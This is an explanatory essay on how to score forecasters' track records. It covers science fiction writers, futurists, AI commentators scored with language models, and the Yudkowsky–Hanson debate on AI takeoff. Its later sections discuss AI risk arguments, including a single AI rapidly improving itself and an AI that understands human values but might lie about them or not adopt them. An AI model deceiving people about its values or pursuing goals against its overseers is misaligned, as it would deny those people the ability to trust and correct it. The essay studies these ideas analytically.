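The remedy is to choose which texts to read before checking how their predictions turned out, and then to score every prediction. A commenter on *Futurism's Track Record*, a forum post about how well people have predicted new technology, warned that a less systematic reader may study only people who were right or spectacularly wrong.

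### Arb's count of three science fiction writers

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, commissioned Arb Research, a small consultancy, to do a count of this kind. He had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity. People often objected that thinkers have a poor record of predicting the distant future, and the economist Tyler Cowen told him to check that record without selecting people who had become famous for being right.

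In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky says he wanted to assess people who had thought about future technology but were famous for something else. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because he vaguely remembered them being called the "Big Three" of science fiction. He glanced at a few articles to see whether their predictions were relevant, but says he did not try the exercise on anyone else and discard the result.

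Arb gathered digital copies of the three writers' books, essays and interviews. This came to 475 files, or about a third of their non-fiction. It ignored their fiction. Its researchers used pattern-matching software and their own reading to pull out every prediction they could find, and dropped those with no bearing on technology. Arb and its contractors then recorded four things about each one:

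- how many years ahead it looked. Most predictions had no date, so Arb generally filled in the average for the same author's dated ones;
- whether it now looks correct, incorrect or ambiguous, with near misses counting as ambiguous;
- whether it was about what technology could do, or about how technology would affect the economy or culture;
- how difficult it was, from 1 (already generally known) through 3 (speculative but on trend) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on).

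Karnofsky's summary covers predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. It gives these shares of correct predictions, leaving out the ambiguous ones:

| Predictions | Asimov | Clarke | Heinlein |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 23 of 52 (44%) | 129 of 277 (47%) | 19 of 60 (32%) |
| About technology only | 11 of 15 (73%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 14 of 34 (41%) |
| Difficulty 4 or 5 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 14 of 24 (58%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |
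| Difficult, about technology and dated | 5 of 6 (83%) | 6 of 11 (55%) | 0 of 1 |

Leaving out the ambiguous predictions makes these figures look more certain than they are. Asimov had 14 of them, so his overall rate is 35% if they all count as failures and 56% if they all count as successes. His 83% in the bottom row is based on six predictions, and someone guessing by coin toss would do at least that well 11% of the time.

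Counting all the predictions did reveal things that chosen examples would hide. Heinlein predicted that people would probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold, which impressed Karnofsky until he found another text in which Heinlein expected medicine to conquer colds, cancer and tooth decay. Someone choosing examples could quote only the prediction that supported their opinion of Heinlein.

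### Karnofsky's verdict

In Arb's own report, *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, Leech (2022) describes the writers as not great but not terrible. Karnofsky called them "fine". He found Asimov impressive. In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents and passages from books on their phone screens. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the ground. Karnofsky thought Clarke was fairly solid, though many of Clarke's predictions were about the details of rocketry and hard to score. Heinlein looked unserious to him.

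Karnofsky admits that he had no clear benchmark for telling a "fine" track record from a "bad" one. Getting half of one's predictions right is impressive if they were surprising, but shows no skill if each had an even chance of coming true, so he relied on his own sense of how hard they were. He also thought the three writers had put very little effort into their predictions. Today's forecasts about AI draw on surveys of hundreds of researchers and on reports that took thousands of hours, so he concluded that they deserve more trust than Asimov's. Even if they are only as good as Asimov's, or as bad as Heinlein's, he would still take seriously the idea that this could be the most important century.

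This is hard to accept for Heinlein, who got one of his 17 difficult predictions right. One could still argue that a 6% chance of something so momentous deserves attention, but that argument depends mostly on the stakes and very little on his track record.

On the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's post, the commenter johnswentworth doubted that more effort means more accuracy. He guessed that the surveys and reports would do somewhat worse than the three novelists, because their authors want to look respectable as well as be right. He pointed to an Open Philanthropy write-up on nanotechnology that opens with a government definition and spends much of its space on two official reports. Arb's data collector replied that the novelists had a huge bias towards being entertaining, but neither had figures to settle the matter.

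Arb's ratings also don't cover how confident the writers were, which matters to anyone deciding whom to defer to. Karnofsky did not ask Arb to rate this because he saw making good predictions and knowing how uncertain they are as separate skills. He discusses *The Year 2000*, a well-known book of forecasts by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. A 2002 paper judged about 45% of the book's forecasts accurate. His colleague Luke Muehlhauser took the forecasts as having 90–95% confidence and concluded that Kahn and Wiener were grossly overconfident. Karnofsky agreed that past forecasters were often overconfident, but thought a 45% hit rate on interesting claims was still respectable.

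Two people with the same hit rate can have very different Brier scores, where lower is better. Someone who gives 45% to each claim, and sees 45% of them come true, scores about 0.25 on average. Someone who gives 90% to the same claims scores 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45, which is much worse. A newcomer who partly defers to someone's 90% estimate therefore needs to know what probabilities that person gave to past claims, as well as how many came true.

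### Disputed resolutions

Arb published its data and offered readers $5 for each entry they got it to change. Several commenters on Karnofsky's post took up the offer, and their exchanges show how much counting predictions depends on interpretation.

In 1949 Heinlein predicted that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. Arb marked this wrong. A commenter called simon objected that Sputnik went up eight years later, so Heinlein seemed to be right. The data collector replied that Heinlein meant mass space travel, since just before the claim, the passage describes an elderly aunt who has retired to the Moon. Simon then checked his own copy and agreed that the context considerably favoured Arb's reading, though he thought Heinlein could have argued that he literally meant any space travel.

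Heinlein also predicted that a continent-wide electronic brain would control all aircraft, and Arb had marked this correct. Simon thought it was plainly false. The data collector agreed that it wasn't correct and changed it to ambiguous, but Simon still called it a complete miss. Another reader wondered why Asimov, in 1990, had expected permanent cities in space within ten years. The data collector looked again, decided the passage gave no such date, and moved the prediction to the unresolved list. Arb refused other requests, such as one to give Asimov partial credit for three-dimensional television.

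A single change like these makes little difference. Turning one of Heinlein's 60 resolved predictions from wrong to right raises his rate by less than two percentage points. Consistently reading vague sentences kindly or harshly is more serious, because it moves many entries in the same direction, and correcting single entries won't remove it. Two commenters showed how large the effect could be when they discussed a set of French postcards from 1899 that imagine the year 2000. One called the vast majority of them comically wrong, while the other thought more than half were accurate if you judge the machines by what they do instead of how they look.

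Counting every prediction in a fixed set of texts also doesn't remove bias from the choice of people. One commenter suspected that only writers whose imagined futures held up well could have become the Big Three, because later readers would find the others ridiculous. Another pointed out that Asimov wrote a great deal of science non-fiction and was a well-known futurologist, and said he would be surprised to hear of anyone from the 1960s with a better record. If that's right, Karnofsky may have included one of the best forecasters of the period by picking names he half remembered.

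### Luu's harsher result

The programmer and blogger Dan Luu also studied futurists in 2022 and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He took names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and looked for predictions old enough to judge. Luu (2026) recalls in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* that he read several whole books for the study and generally stopped reading only when an author kept repeating himself.

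Luu rated 7% of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions as accurate, 3% of the physicist Michio Kaku's and 10% of the business writer Patrick Dixon's. Most of the others on the list got no percentage because their predictions were too vague, too distant or too few, but the ones Luu could judge mostly did badly too. To see what good forecasters do differently, Luu added some people he remembered as having done well, and acknowledged that choosing them from memory could introduce bias. Of these, the programmer Steve Yegge got 50% and the economist Bryan Caplan 100%. Caplan mostly made very conservative predictions, often by betting against other people's rash ones, so his score isn't directly comparable with Yegge's. Arb rated the difficulty of predictions to deal with this problem.

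Luu scored Kurzweil at 7% using the same list of predictions for which his admirers often credit him with 86%. Other assessments fall in between. Karnofsky cites a 2013 project that found about as many of Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 true or weakly true as false or weakly false, and a 2020 follow-up that found almost three times as many false as true among his forecasts for 2019. These projects scored different lists, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the predictions and how much from the graders.

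One cause of disagreement is how to treat a prediction that comes true late. Karnofsky rates Kurzweil's record between mediocre and fine, too aggressive overall but with notable hits. Luu is much less lenient. He describes futurists who could say that a quarter of their predictions came true but took two to twenty times as long as expected, and who count this as having been right. He also accuses some present-day longtermists, people who give great importance to the far future, of similarly generous scoring in favour of their own views.

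Luu cared as much about how forecasters reasoned as about how often they were right. He thought the poor forecasters applied one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth, to every subject and did not seriously study their mistakes, while the better ones knew a field deeply and tended to learn from their errors. His examples fit this explanation, but he had picked the better forecasters partly because they had done well, so it is more of a hypothesis than a finding.

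Karnofsky's and Luu's studies are hard to reconcile, and neither gives a general rate of accuracy for people who think about the future. Luu graded people who made a career of bold claims, Arb graded novelists, and the two used different rules. A newcomer who wants to know how well a particular AI researcher predicts will need to get that researcher's own writings scored.

### Scoring with language models

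Scoring a whole body of work by hand takes a lot of work. Arb's project took around eight person-weeks, five of them spent collecting the texts. In *Who's track record of AI predictions would you like to see evaluated?*, Spicer (2025) wrote that he was trying to automate parts of the method to score many more thinkers. He worked at Sage, an organisation that builds forecasting tools.

Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* describes a trial on one newspaper article by Asimov. Spicer first asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to list the article's predictions. It listed between 6 and 17 from one run to the next, even with its settings fixed to reduce variation. A later OpenAI model, o1, was more consistent, listing between 12 and 17. Spicer then had a model score each prediction 2 if it was clearly right, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if it was clearly wrong, much as Arb had done.

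Spicer checked the results against Arb's. Arb had found 14 predictions in the article. In a run that Spicer considered representative, the model listed 15. Together these matched 10 of Arb's, and the model gave 7 of those 10 the same score as Arb had. Two of the four it missed were about birth rates, which Spicer thought the model had excluded as unrelated to technology. The other two were about a space station and a return to the Moon, which it had probably merged with other predictions about space.

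This is weak evidence, though Spicer called it promising. With agreement on seven out of ten predictions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 90%. Counting the predictions it missed, the model agreed with Arb on only half of Arb's 14. Spicer had also adjusted his instructions a few times to bring the scores closer to Arb's, so agreement on a fresh article might be lower. He used another model to decide which predictions matched. Agreeing with Arb also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since Arb's data has needed corrections. Spicer expected to reach about 90% agreement with more examples, and language models have improved a great deal since. He was less sure that the method would work on texts whose predictions are only implied, as in much writing about AI risk.

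### Counts of living commentators

Since then, several people have used language models to score commentators on AI who are still writing. The largest count is of predictions by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known critics of today's AI systems. One reader of Spicer's post had commented that he himself could have named Marcus, but only because he disagreed with Marcus and expected his record to look bad. The reader asked Spicer to choose people more or less at random instead.

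In early 2026 a programmer who goes by davegoldblatt had Claude and ChatGPT go through all 474 posts Marcus had published in his newsletter since May 2022. The models extracted 2,218 testable claims and found that Marcus was right more often than wrong on those they could check. He did best on specific, technical criticisms of AI systems.

However, no human had verified the verdicts. In a Hacker News discussion reproduced by the site frontpage, davegoldblatt conceded that it was circular to have language models judge claims about language models. He said that ChatGPT and Claude agreed on large groups of claims, such as those about security flaws, but not on borderline cases. Their agreement is some reassurance, but two models that learned from much the same text may share mistakes, as Goldman's followers do.

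Commenters also disputed what the total meant. One accused Marcus of attaching obvious claims, such as that language models make mistakes, to grand, unfalsifiable predictions of a crash. Another suggested linking the claims into chains, so that a true claim would earn less credit if Marcus had used it to support a false one. A third said that Marcus was marked wrong in the dataset about the coming crash, the prediction he is best known for. Someone can be right about most of 2,218 claims and still be wrong about the few that matter to the reader.

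*Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, from Marcus's newsletter, reports that 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions about 2025 proved correct. The list is short and he graded it himself, but he had at least said which predictions he was most confident about.

Luu (2026) assessed the predictions of Ed Zitron, another critic of the AI industry, after reading a Reddit user's list of Zitron's failures and wondering whether it was cherry-picked. He could not reuse his method of reading until an author repeats himself, because he found Zitron so repetitive that he would have had to stop almost at once. Instead, he asked ChatGPT to list Zitron's predictions without favouring hits or misses, then read or skimmed the posts it linked to. Luu found Zitron wrong on nearly everything that had resolved. For example, Zitron said in November 2024 that Meta was a dying company, but its revenue grew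 by 22% in 2025. Luu's tone is scornful, and he warned that his post almost certainly contained errors because reading many bad arguments in a row tends to make people careless. Zitron's record may well be as poor as Luu says, but ChatGPT chose the predictions that Luu scored, and we don't know what it left out.

His difficulty with repeated predictions applies to any large count. If someone makes the same wrong prediction in fifty posts, counting it as fifty separate failures would be misleading, because the fifty predictions must all be right or all be wrong. Two thousand claims from one newsletter may contain far fewer independent ones.

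Luu also left out claims that were almost certain to come true. Zitron had written that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money. The Reddit user had wrongly counted this prediction as a failure. Luu thought it shouldn't count as a success either, because a company that is losing money has hardly any other options.

Trivial claims can make a poor forecaster's average look good. Suppose someone makes ten real predictions at 99% confidence and all ten fail, for an average Brier score of 0.98. He then adds ninety near-certainties at 99.9%, and all of them come true. His average over the hundred falls to about 0.10, nearly as good as the 0.09 of a perfectly calibrated person who always says 90%. So whoever does the counting has to leave out trivial claims or weight them by difficulty, which again gives that person some freedom to choose. This does less harm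 if they write down the rule first and publish what it excluded. One of Spicer's readers asked for a database with the exact wording of every statement, which would let others check the count.

People have also scored smaller, fixed sets of predictions. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* grades the major predictions in a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who expected AGI by 2027. As of mid-2026, it rates three as on track, one as clearly wrong, and four as open or too early to grade. The AI Prophecy Index (2025), an anonymous website, follows 22 forecasts by Aschenbrenner, 22 by the researcher Carl Shulman, and 12 by Ajeya Cotra, who is known for her estimates of when transformative AI will arrive. A newcomer is more likely to defer to people like these on AI risk than to Marcus or Zitron. But Shulman and Cotra have written at length for years, so a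 dozen or two forecasts each can hardly be everything they predicted.

The State of AI Report, an annual survey of the field, is the clearest example. Each edition ends with roughly ten predictions for the next twelve months, chosen by the publishers, who grade them in the following year's report. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, 33 were right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. That is 48% right, or 57% with half credit for the partly right ones. The publishers grade their own predictions, but they can't quietly drop a failure from a list they have already printed.

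### Comparison sets

Hit rates of 44%, 48% and 7% mean little until we know how other people would have done on the same questions. We can learn this from a comparison set, which is a group of other people's predictions, scored by the same rules and ideally about the same events. A commenter on Karnofsky's post proposed looking up what sceptics said at the time about each of the futurists' predictions, and how often the sceptics were right. Asimov's 48% on difficult predictions is excellent if his contemporaries would have got 20% of them right, but worse than his contemporaries if they would have got 60%. Arb's difficulty scale substitutes for this information, but it depends on somebody today guessing what seemed obvious in 1964.

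Such a set is easier to collect for AI because so many people make predictions about the same year. *2025 in AI predictions* collects many of these. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which the post rates mostly false. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and none did. But whoever compiles such a list still chooses whom to include, and bold claims are the easiest to remember. The people on the list also answered different questions, so one person may have a worse record than another because their questions were harder.

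A survey avoids both problems by putting the same questions to everyone before the answers are known. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses one such survey, in which the website AI Digest asked people to forecast a year of AI progress. Nobody has to rate the difficulty of the questions, since every participant faces the same ones. But a survey covers only the people who take part, and it can't show what they believed in 2008.

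### People who say little

Even a complete count covers only the predictions a person made. A commenter on *Futurism's Track Record* thought futurists' worst failures were the things they never predicted, including home computers, the web and the fall of the Soviet Union. Someone replied that a 1946 story by Murray Leinster had described networked home computers. Others pointed out that magazines printed so much science fiction that one could find a match for almost any invention, which is again the problem of choosing examples afterwards. Whether or not Leinster's story counts as a prediction, most people of his time said nothing about home computers, and a count of their predictions would not show this as a mistake.

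Counting every prediction may also encourage people to make fewer or vaguer ones, since a researcher who has never published a forecast has no failures for a critic to find. Luu noticed that after some of Zitron's dated predictions failed, Zitron wrote that it wasn't very useful to attach things to a time, and from then on gave dates less often. In 2022, Yudkowsky was already reluctant to name years.

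A perfect record on a few predictions is weak evidence of good calibration. If someone has made only two claims at 90% confidence and both came true, the likelihood ratio is (0.9 / 0.5)², or about 3 to 1 in favour of good calibration over chance. For someone who has made twenty such claims and got eighteen right, it is about 1,600 to 1. Yet the first person's hit rate is 100% and the second's is 90%, so ranking people by hit rate puts the first person higher.

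## Scoring claims that gave no date or probability

Most early writing about AI risk makes predictions without dates or probabilities. A Brier score requires a stated probability and a settled outcome, so anyone scoring these predictions has to supply the missing date and probability.

Yudkowsky, for example, once wrote that he expected AI "to be mostly about algorithms rather than lots of hardware". He may have meant the first advanced AI that people would build, or the most efficient one that anybody could build. "Expected" might mean 60% or 95%. Today's huge data centres may already show that he was wrong, or the question may stay open until somebody builds an AI as able as a person. He also looks worse when compared with a rival who stressed hardware than with one who thought AI would go nowhere. Sensible scorers can settle these points differently and reach opposite verdicts.

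*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a LessWrong post from 2023, avoids some of this problem by comparing how surprised each man would have been by later events. If the next fifteen years would have seemed much stranger to someone who believed Hanson in 2008 than to someone who believed Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky scores better. This is an informal likelihood ratio. Suppose later events had a probability of 10% on Yudkowsky's view and 50% on Hanson's. The ratio would be 5 to 1 in Hanson's favour, but neither man stated these figures, so the scorer has to make them up. The ratio also measures only how well each man did relative to the other. It would still be 5 to 1 if the probabilities were 1% and 5%, even though events would then have been very surprising on both views.

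When two people expect the same thing, the ratio is 1 and the outcome favors neither of them. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made this point to Yudkowsky in a discussion about how suddenly AI will advance. He said that if they turned out to agree about the next five years, Yudkowsky shouldn't later cite those years as support for his view.

A scorer should also hold hits and misses to the same standard. One critic of Yudkowsky had refused to count his successful predictions as a track record because they had no probabilities, then shared Garfinkel's list of failures, most of which had none either. A commenter called this unfair, arguing that the chemist Linus Pauling's discoveries and his bad arguments for huge doses of vitamin C are both evidence of his judgement, though Pauling stated neither as a probability. The critic replied that he didn't regard Garfinkel's list as a proper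 track record, but that anyone may point out apparent mistakes by a person who claims to have foreseen events well. That is reasonable if he also lets defenders cite equally informal successes.

### The debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and debated in person in June 2011, according to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a reference page on LessWrong. MIRI published the exchanges as an e-book in 2013, along with a later report by Yudkowsky. People tend to call all of it the 2008 debate, although some of the best-known passages come from 2011.

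"Foom" was Yudkowsky's name for a fast takeoff by a single AI, over weeks or hours. Hanson also expected machine intelligence to speed up growth enormously, but he thought that many machines and their owners would improve together, as firms in an economy do. Both men thought such machines would probably arrive this century, and neither claimed to know when. They therefore argued mainly about how the change would happen, and a scorer can split their views on this into several claims and judge each one separately.

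### A small team with a small computer

In 2011 Yudkowsky described a programming team much like the AI projects of the time. The team would add some deep insights of its own to published research, go into a basement, and build an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. Hanson thought most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

Garfinkel, in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, thought that the decade after the debate fitted Hanson's side better. The evidence still fits Hanson's side better in 2026, when the leading systems come from large companies. Yudkowsky's claim is strictly speaking still open, because nobody has yet built the self-improving AI he described, but a small group would now have to overtake those companies for him to be right.

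Readers can disagree even about what a scorer meant, as they did with Christiano. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes him as having taken over from Hanson as the main defender of gradual progress. He once gave two examples of Yudkowsky's predictions that bear on how science works: "incorrectly predicting" that physicists would be wrong about the Higgs boson, and expressing the view that real AI would probably come from a small group. Someone reported that Christiano had called the small-group prediction a failure. Another reader objected that "incorrectly" applied only to the Higgs prediction, which is the most natural reading of the sentence.

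Yudkowsky roughly estimated that a 2008 desktop could run a mind about as smart as a human's, and that one from 1996 might be enough. He had some evidence that hardware was not the main obstacle. In a December 2008 post, he noted that Hans Moravec, who had estimated the brain's computing power, had expected AI to arrive by then. The supercomputers of 2008 were even larger than Moravec had predicted, but there was still no AI. Hanson thought that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to apply old methods "more vigorously".

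The 2023 scorer gives Hanson a clear win here. People usually date the rise of deep learning to AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. The scorer thinks its most important feature was that its makers ran it on graphics chips, which let them train a far larger network. Between 2012 and 2020, the computing power used to train AI systems doubled about every six months, and the scorer says this growth was nearly always key to the systems' improvement.

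One of several replies from Yudkowsky's defenders compared sending today's chips back to 2008 with sending back only the research papers. The commenter thought people with the papers would have got a long way on the machines they had, while people with the chips would first have had to invent the methods. Another defender pointed out that an ordinary laptop can run a language model once somebody else has trained it. The scorer replied that such models are much less capable than the largest ones and can't go on learning, so they are a poor match for a human-level mind on a desktop.

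Yudkowsky suggested that the field relies on huge amounts of computing power because of its researchers' limits, rather than a basic fact about computer science. That may be true, and the use of large data centres can't refute it, because it is a claim about what someone cleverer could do with less computing power. But a forecaster has to predict what real researchers will do, limits included. Anyone who relied on Yudkowsky's forecast in 2008 would have been badly surprised by the next decade. He later admitted that he too was unpleasantly surprised by how fast systems improve with more computing power.

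### A few insights and a sudden jump

Yudkowsky guessed that about ten insights separated the AI of the time from human-level AI, and that perhaps only one or two of them were important. Hanson thought powerful insights were rare, and that progress would mostly come from many small improvements, as it did with aeroplanes.

Whether the evidence favors Hanson or Yudkowsky depends heavily on what counts as an insight. The scorer quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that the language model GPT-4 improved on its predecessor GPT-3 through a hundred little things, which sounds like Hanson's view. A commenter replied that the transformer, the network design behind both models, rests on a very simple idea, and that GPT-4 differs from GPT-3 mostly in using more computing power. The commenter thought people tend to drop the small tricks in the first system to reach a new level once they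 understand it better. If the commenter is right, Yudkowsky was right that few insights were needed but wrong about how much hardware would be needed alongside them.

Yudkowsky has claimed more than this. He told Richard Ngo that he had predicted that relatively simple designs would work across many subjects, and recalled telling Hanson that humans have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex". The scorer searched the e-book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and could not find that argument, though Yudkowsky may have made it elsewhere. The e-book does contain an argument that an AI able to do advanced biology research would have to be able to learn many other jobs, just as an economy that can make toasters can presumably make dishwashers too. This is a prediction that capable AI will be broad, not that its design will be simple.

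The claim about speed is still open. Yudkowsky said weeks or hours, but he was describing how long the jump would take once it began, so years of gradual progress beforehand do not refute him. Readers also disagree about how large a jump he predicted. Hanson asked about output growing by twenty orders of magnitude in a week. Garfinkel's post says Yudkowsky suggested this was at least plausible, but a note to the post gives Yudkowsky's actual answer, that the figure "doesn't sound right" unless it refers to the last stage, after the AI has nanotechnology. He allowed some years for bringing the AI to a critical point, then growth of two to six orders of magnitude before nanotechnology arrived. Garfinkel is right that the prediction would be extreme even with half as many orders of magnitude and some delay, but the delay makes it more compatible with what has happened so far.

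Yudkowsky's 2008 warning that "you can't count on warning, or time to react" is even harder to score. He compared AI to a lump of plutonium just past the critical point, which can kill before anyone has drawn a breath. Read literally, the warning is advice not to rely on advance notice, and it would be consistent with decades of visible warning, though a reader could take it as a forecast that there will be none. Advice of this kind may well be sound, but it shouldn't earn anyone credit as a prediction.

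### The Cyc project

Yudkowsky's clearest win concerns Cyc, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat's project to give a machine common sense. Its staff enter facts by hand in logical form, such as linking "Bob" to "engineer" through "works as", and a program combines the facts into chains of proof. Hanson called the collection "truly spectacular" in size and scope. He expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge if knowing a lot mattered nearly as much as Lenat believed.

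Yudkowsky proposed testing a system by replacing all its English names with random strings of letters and seeing what it can still do. A chess computer would play just as well, because its play doesn't depend on English names. He thought Cyc might still understand the number four, but that it knew nothing about the real world.

Today's language models don't need Cyc's database, and both Garfinkel and the 2023 scorer count this claim against Hanson. By 2011 Hanson had conceded that Cyc might have too little content, or the wrong kind. A determined defender could add that the company behind Cyc still had customers in 2023 and might yet succeed. Any claim without a deadline can be defended this way, so the scorer asks how surprising the outcome is rather than whether it strictly refutes the claim.

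Hanson praised Cyc because he believed that "content", the knowledge people have built up over the centuries, would matter more than clever design. He was wrong if content means facts that experts type in, but he did well if it means human knowledge in any form, because companies train language models on a large share of everything people have written. Google's "PaLM 2 Technical Report" credits 18 people with work on data, more than it credits with work on the model's design. Garfinkel chose the broad reading and gave Hanson credit for stressing data. A commenter on the 2023 post preferred the narrow reading, and argued that Hanson's view made intelligence depend on custom engineering for each skill, which implied that deep learning couldn't work. A scorer who blames Hanson for Cyc under the narrow reading can't also praise him for predicting the importance of data under the broad one, unless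 Hanson made both claims.

### Who came off better

| Claim | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Better supported by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds the first powerful AI | A small team | A large community | Hanson, though still open |
| Computing power | A 2008 desktop could be enough | Cheaper hardware brings success | Hanson |
| Insights needed | About ten, or fewer | Many small ones | Depends on what counts as an insight |
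| Speed | A jump within weeks or hours | Growth shared across the economy | Open |
| Hand-built knowledge | Cyc is nearly worthless | Cyc is promising | Yudkowsky |

The 2023 scorer left out the small-team claim and counted three others. One was that AI would arrive before brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain and running it on a computer. Hanson had thought emulation slightly more likely to come first. Machine learning has since advanced much faster than emulation, so Yudkowsky gets credit for this claim, but only a little because both men were very unsure.

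The other two concerned sharing. Yudkowsky thought that AIs would find it hard to pass on what they had learned, even to AIs with the same design, and that improvements to one AI would mostly not carry over to others. If so, a single AI could pull far ahead of the rest. Hanson replied that new technologies begin in many styles and then settle on a standard, which makes sharing easier. The scorer gave both points to Hanson, because most AI systems now use similar networks and an improvement to the transformer would help with speech, images and text.

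Two commenters would have scored the point about shared knowledge in Yudkowsky's favor. One said that developers mostly retrain their systems and throw the old ones away. Another argument was that researchers can combine two networks by averaging their internal numbers, but this works when the networks began their training together, which most large language models did not. Others replied that researchers had joined language models to vision models without retraining either from scratch.

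Some invented likelihood ratios show how much these choices matter. Suppose Yudkowsky gets 10 to 1 for Cyc and 2 to 1 for AI before brain emulation, while Hanson gets 10 to 1 for computing power and 3 to 1 for each of the two claims about sharing. Multiplying gives Yudkowsky 10 × 2 = 20 and Hanson 10 × 3 × 3 = 90, so Hanson leads by 4.5 to 1. If the two claims about sharing are really one, Hanson's total drops to 30 and his lead to 1.5 to 1. If that one claim goes to Yudkowsky instead, he leads by 60 to 10. Multiplying also requires independent claims, and these aren't independent, because each man derived several of his from one general picture of how intelligence works.

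The scorer concluded that Hanson probably did a little better than Yudkowsky, but said a reader who gave Cyc enormous weight could call it a draw. Garfinkel preferred Hanson on the central question but found Yudkowsky more reasonable in some other respects.

Yudkowsky has said that he came off better than Hanson, and that reality turned out to be even further from Hanson's position than his own was, because simple designs proved so general. He may be right about simplicity, but a forecast is still wrong if reality goes further than it predicted. If Hanson's position is 2 on some scale, Yudkowsky's is 6 and the truth is 9, Yudkowsky is closer but has missed by 3. On computing power, reality moved in the opposite direction, towards Hanson. The evidence therefore doesn't support Yudkowsky's general claim to have won, or an equally general claim that he lost.

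Part of the apparent gap between Hanson's and Yudkowsky's estimates of AI doom may be a disagreement about which futures are bad, which makes it harder to use the result to decide whose view of the danger to adopt. The scorer reported that Hanson puts the chance of doom below 1% and Yudkowsky puts it above 99%. A commenter replied that Hanson had given about 30% for human extinction within a year of human-level AI. Another pointed out that Hanson might be content with a future in which AIs replace us and settle the stars, which Yudkowsky would call doom.

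### Whether AI was supposed to misunderstand us

In 2023 people began to argue about another old claim, from Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. In the essay, you ask a wish-granting device to get your mother away from the centre of a burning building, and it may throw her out because you forgot to mention that you want her alive and unhurt. Some people read this as a prediction that AI would lack common sense. GPT-4 could follow ordinary instructions sensibly and give reasonable answers to ethical questions, so they concluded that Yudkowsky had been wrong.

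Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, rejected that version of the charge and made a narrower one. It helps to keep three claims apart:

- AI will not understand what people value;
- it is hard to get a usable statement of what people value, one that can tell us how good any outcome is about as reliably as an ordinary person can;
- it is hard to make an AI adopt those values as its own.

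Barnett agreed that MIRI's writers never made the first claim and always made the last. He argued that they had also made the middle one, about what MIRI called the value identification problem, and that GPT-4 was evidence against it. An AI that understands our values might still lie about them or keep silent, so understanding alone doesn't give us a usable statement of them. GPT-4 will say, when asked, whether an outcome is good or bad, though Barnett did not claim that it cares about our values.

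Several texts supported Barnett. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he described the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, and he called this "pretty realistic" as a picture of AI. He also divided the work into giving the AI the right objective and making sure it pursues that objective. Barnett doubted that near-future AIs would fail dramatically at anything like the cauldron task.

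Yudkowsky replied in the comments that at no time since 1996 had he thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He had argued that human wishes are very complicated, which makes them harder to get into an AI's preferences than something simple would be. He said that getting them into the AI's predictions is a different and much easier task. He compared GPT-4's good answers to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which don't bring the inventor any closer to solving the main problem.

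Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, granted that the device in the essay is bad at language, but said that the argument doesn't depend on this, because a device that talked well would still need the right goals. Soares wrote that he only partly understood Barnett's argument, unless it was the claim they both rejected, that MIRI had expected AI to struggle to understand ethics. Barnett complained that Yudkowsky had responded to a position that Barnett had explicitly disowned.

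MIRI's 2017 research agenda, which Barnett quotes at length, supports each side in part. It treats specifying values as a serious problem, but the approach it suggests is close to the one that worked. It says that writing out people's full intentions for a machine is implausible "if not impossible", even for simple tasks, and that a system that can work out the intended goals is not enough, because someone must build it to pursue them. It expects designers to have AI learn values from examples, just as AI learns to recognise cats in pictures although nobody can write down a rule for what a cat looks like. GPT-4 acquired its common sense in roughly this way.

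MIRI's writers made a more definite mistake about timing. Barnett suspected that they had expected AI to master language only just before it could outdo people at everything, when it would be too late to help with alignment. In 2010 someone wrote that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence, and Yudkowsky replied "Well said". One approving comment is weak evidence, but Bensinger confirmed that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to reach the level of GPT-3 or GPT-4 in language so early, before it could match people in general scientific ability. He called this an update to some of their models. We can check a predicted order of events without dates, and here MIRI's writers had the order wrong or at least expected much too short a gap.

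### How much the mistake should count

Even if Barnett is right about the texts, how much this affects Yudkowsky's credence in doom depends on how much of the difficulty Yudkowsky attributed to specifying values. In Barnett's own summary of MIRI's position, about 99% of the problem is pointing an AI at any chosen goal and 1% is choosing the right one, so solving the 1% would barely change the outlook. Soares likewise wrote that he had "long said" that most of the problem was in the pointing. Without a published split from before GPT-4, outsiders can't easily tell whether this was the original weighting.

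Commenters discussed what GPT-4 had changed. One suggested that programmers can now describe human values in a very short program that asks GPT what is good. Someone replied that the program could just as well call a random phone number and ask whoever answers. Others thought this comparison was unfair because a person on the phone is slower than the AI and lacks its information, whereas a language model could be part of the AI and follow its reasoning.

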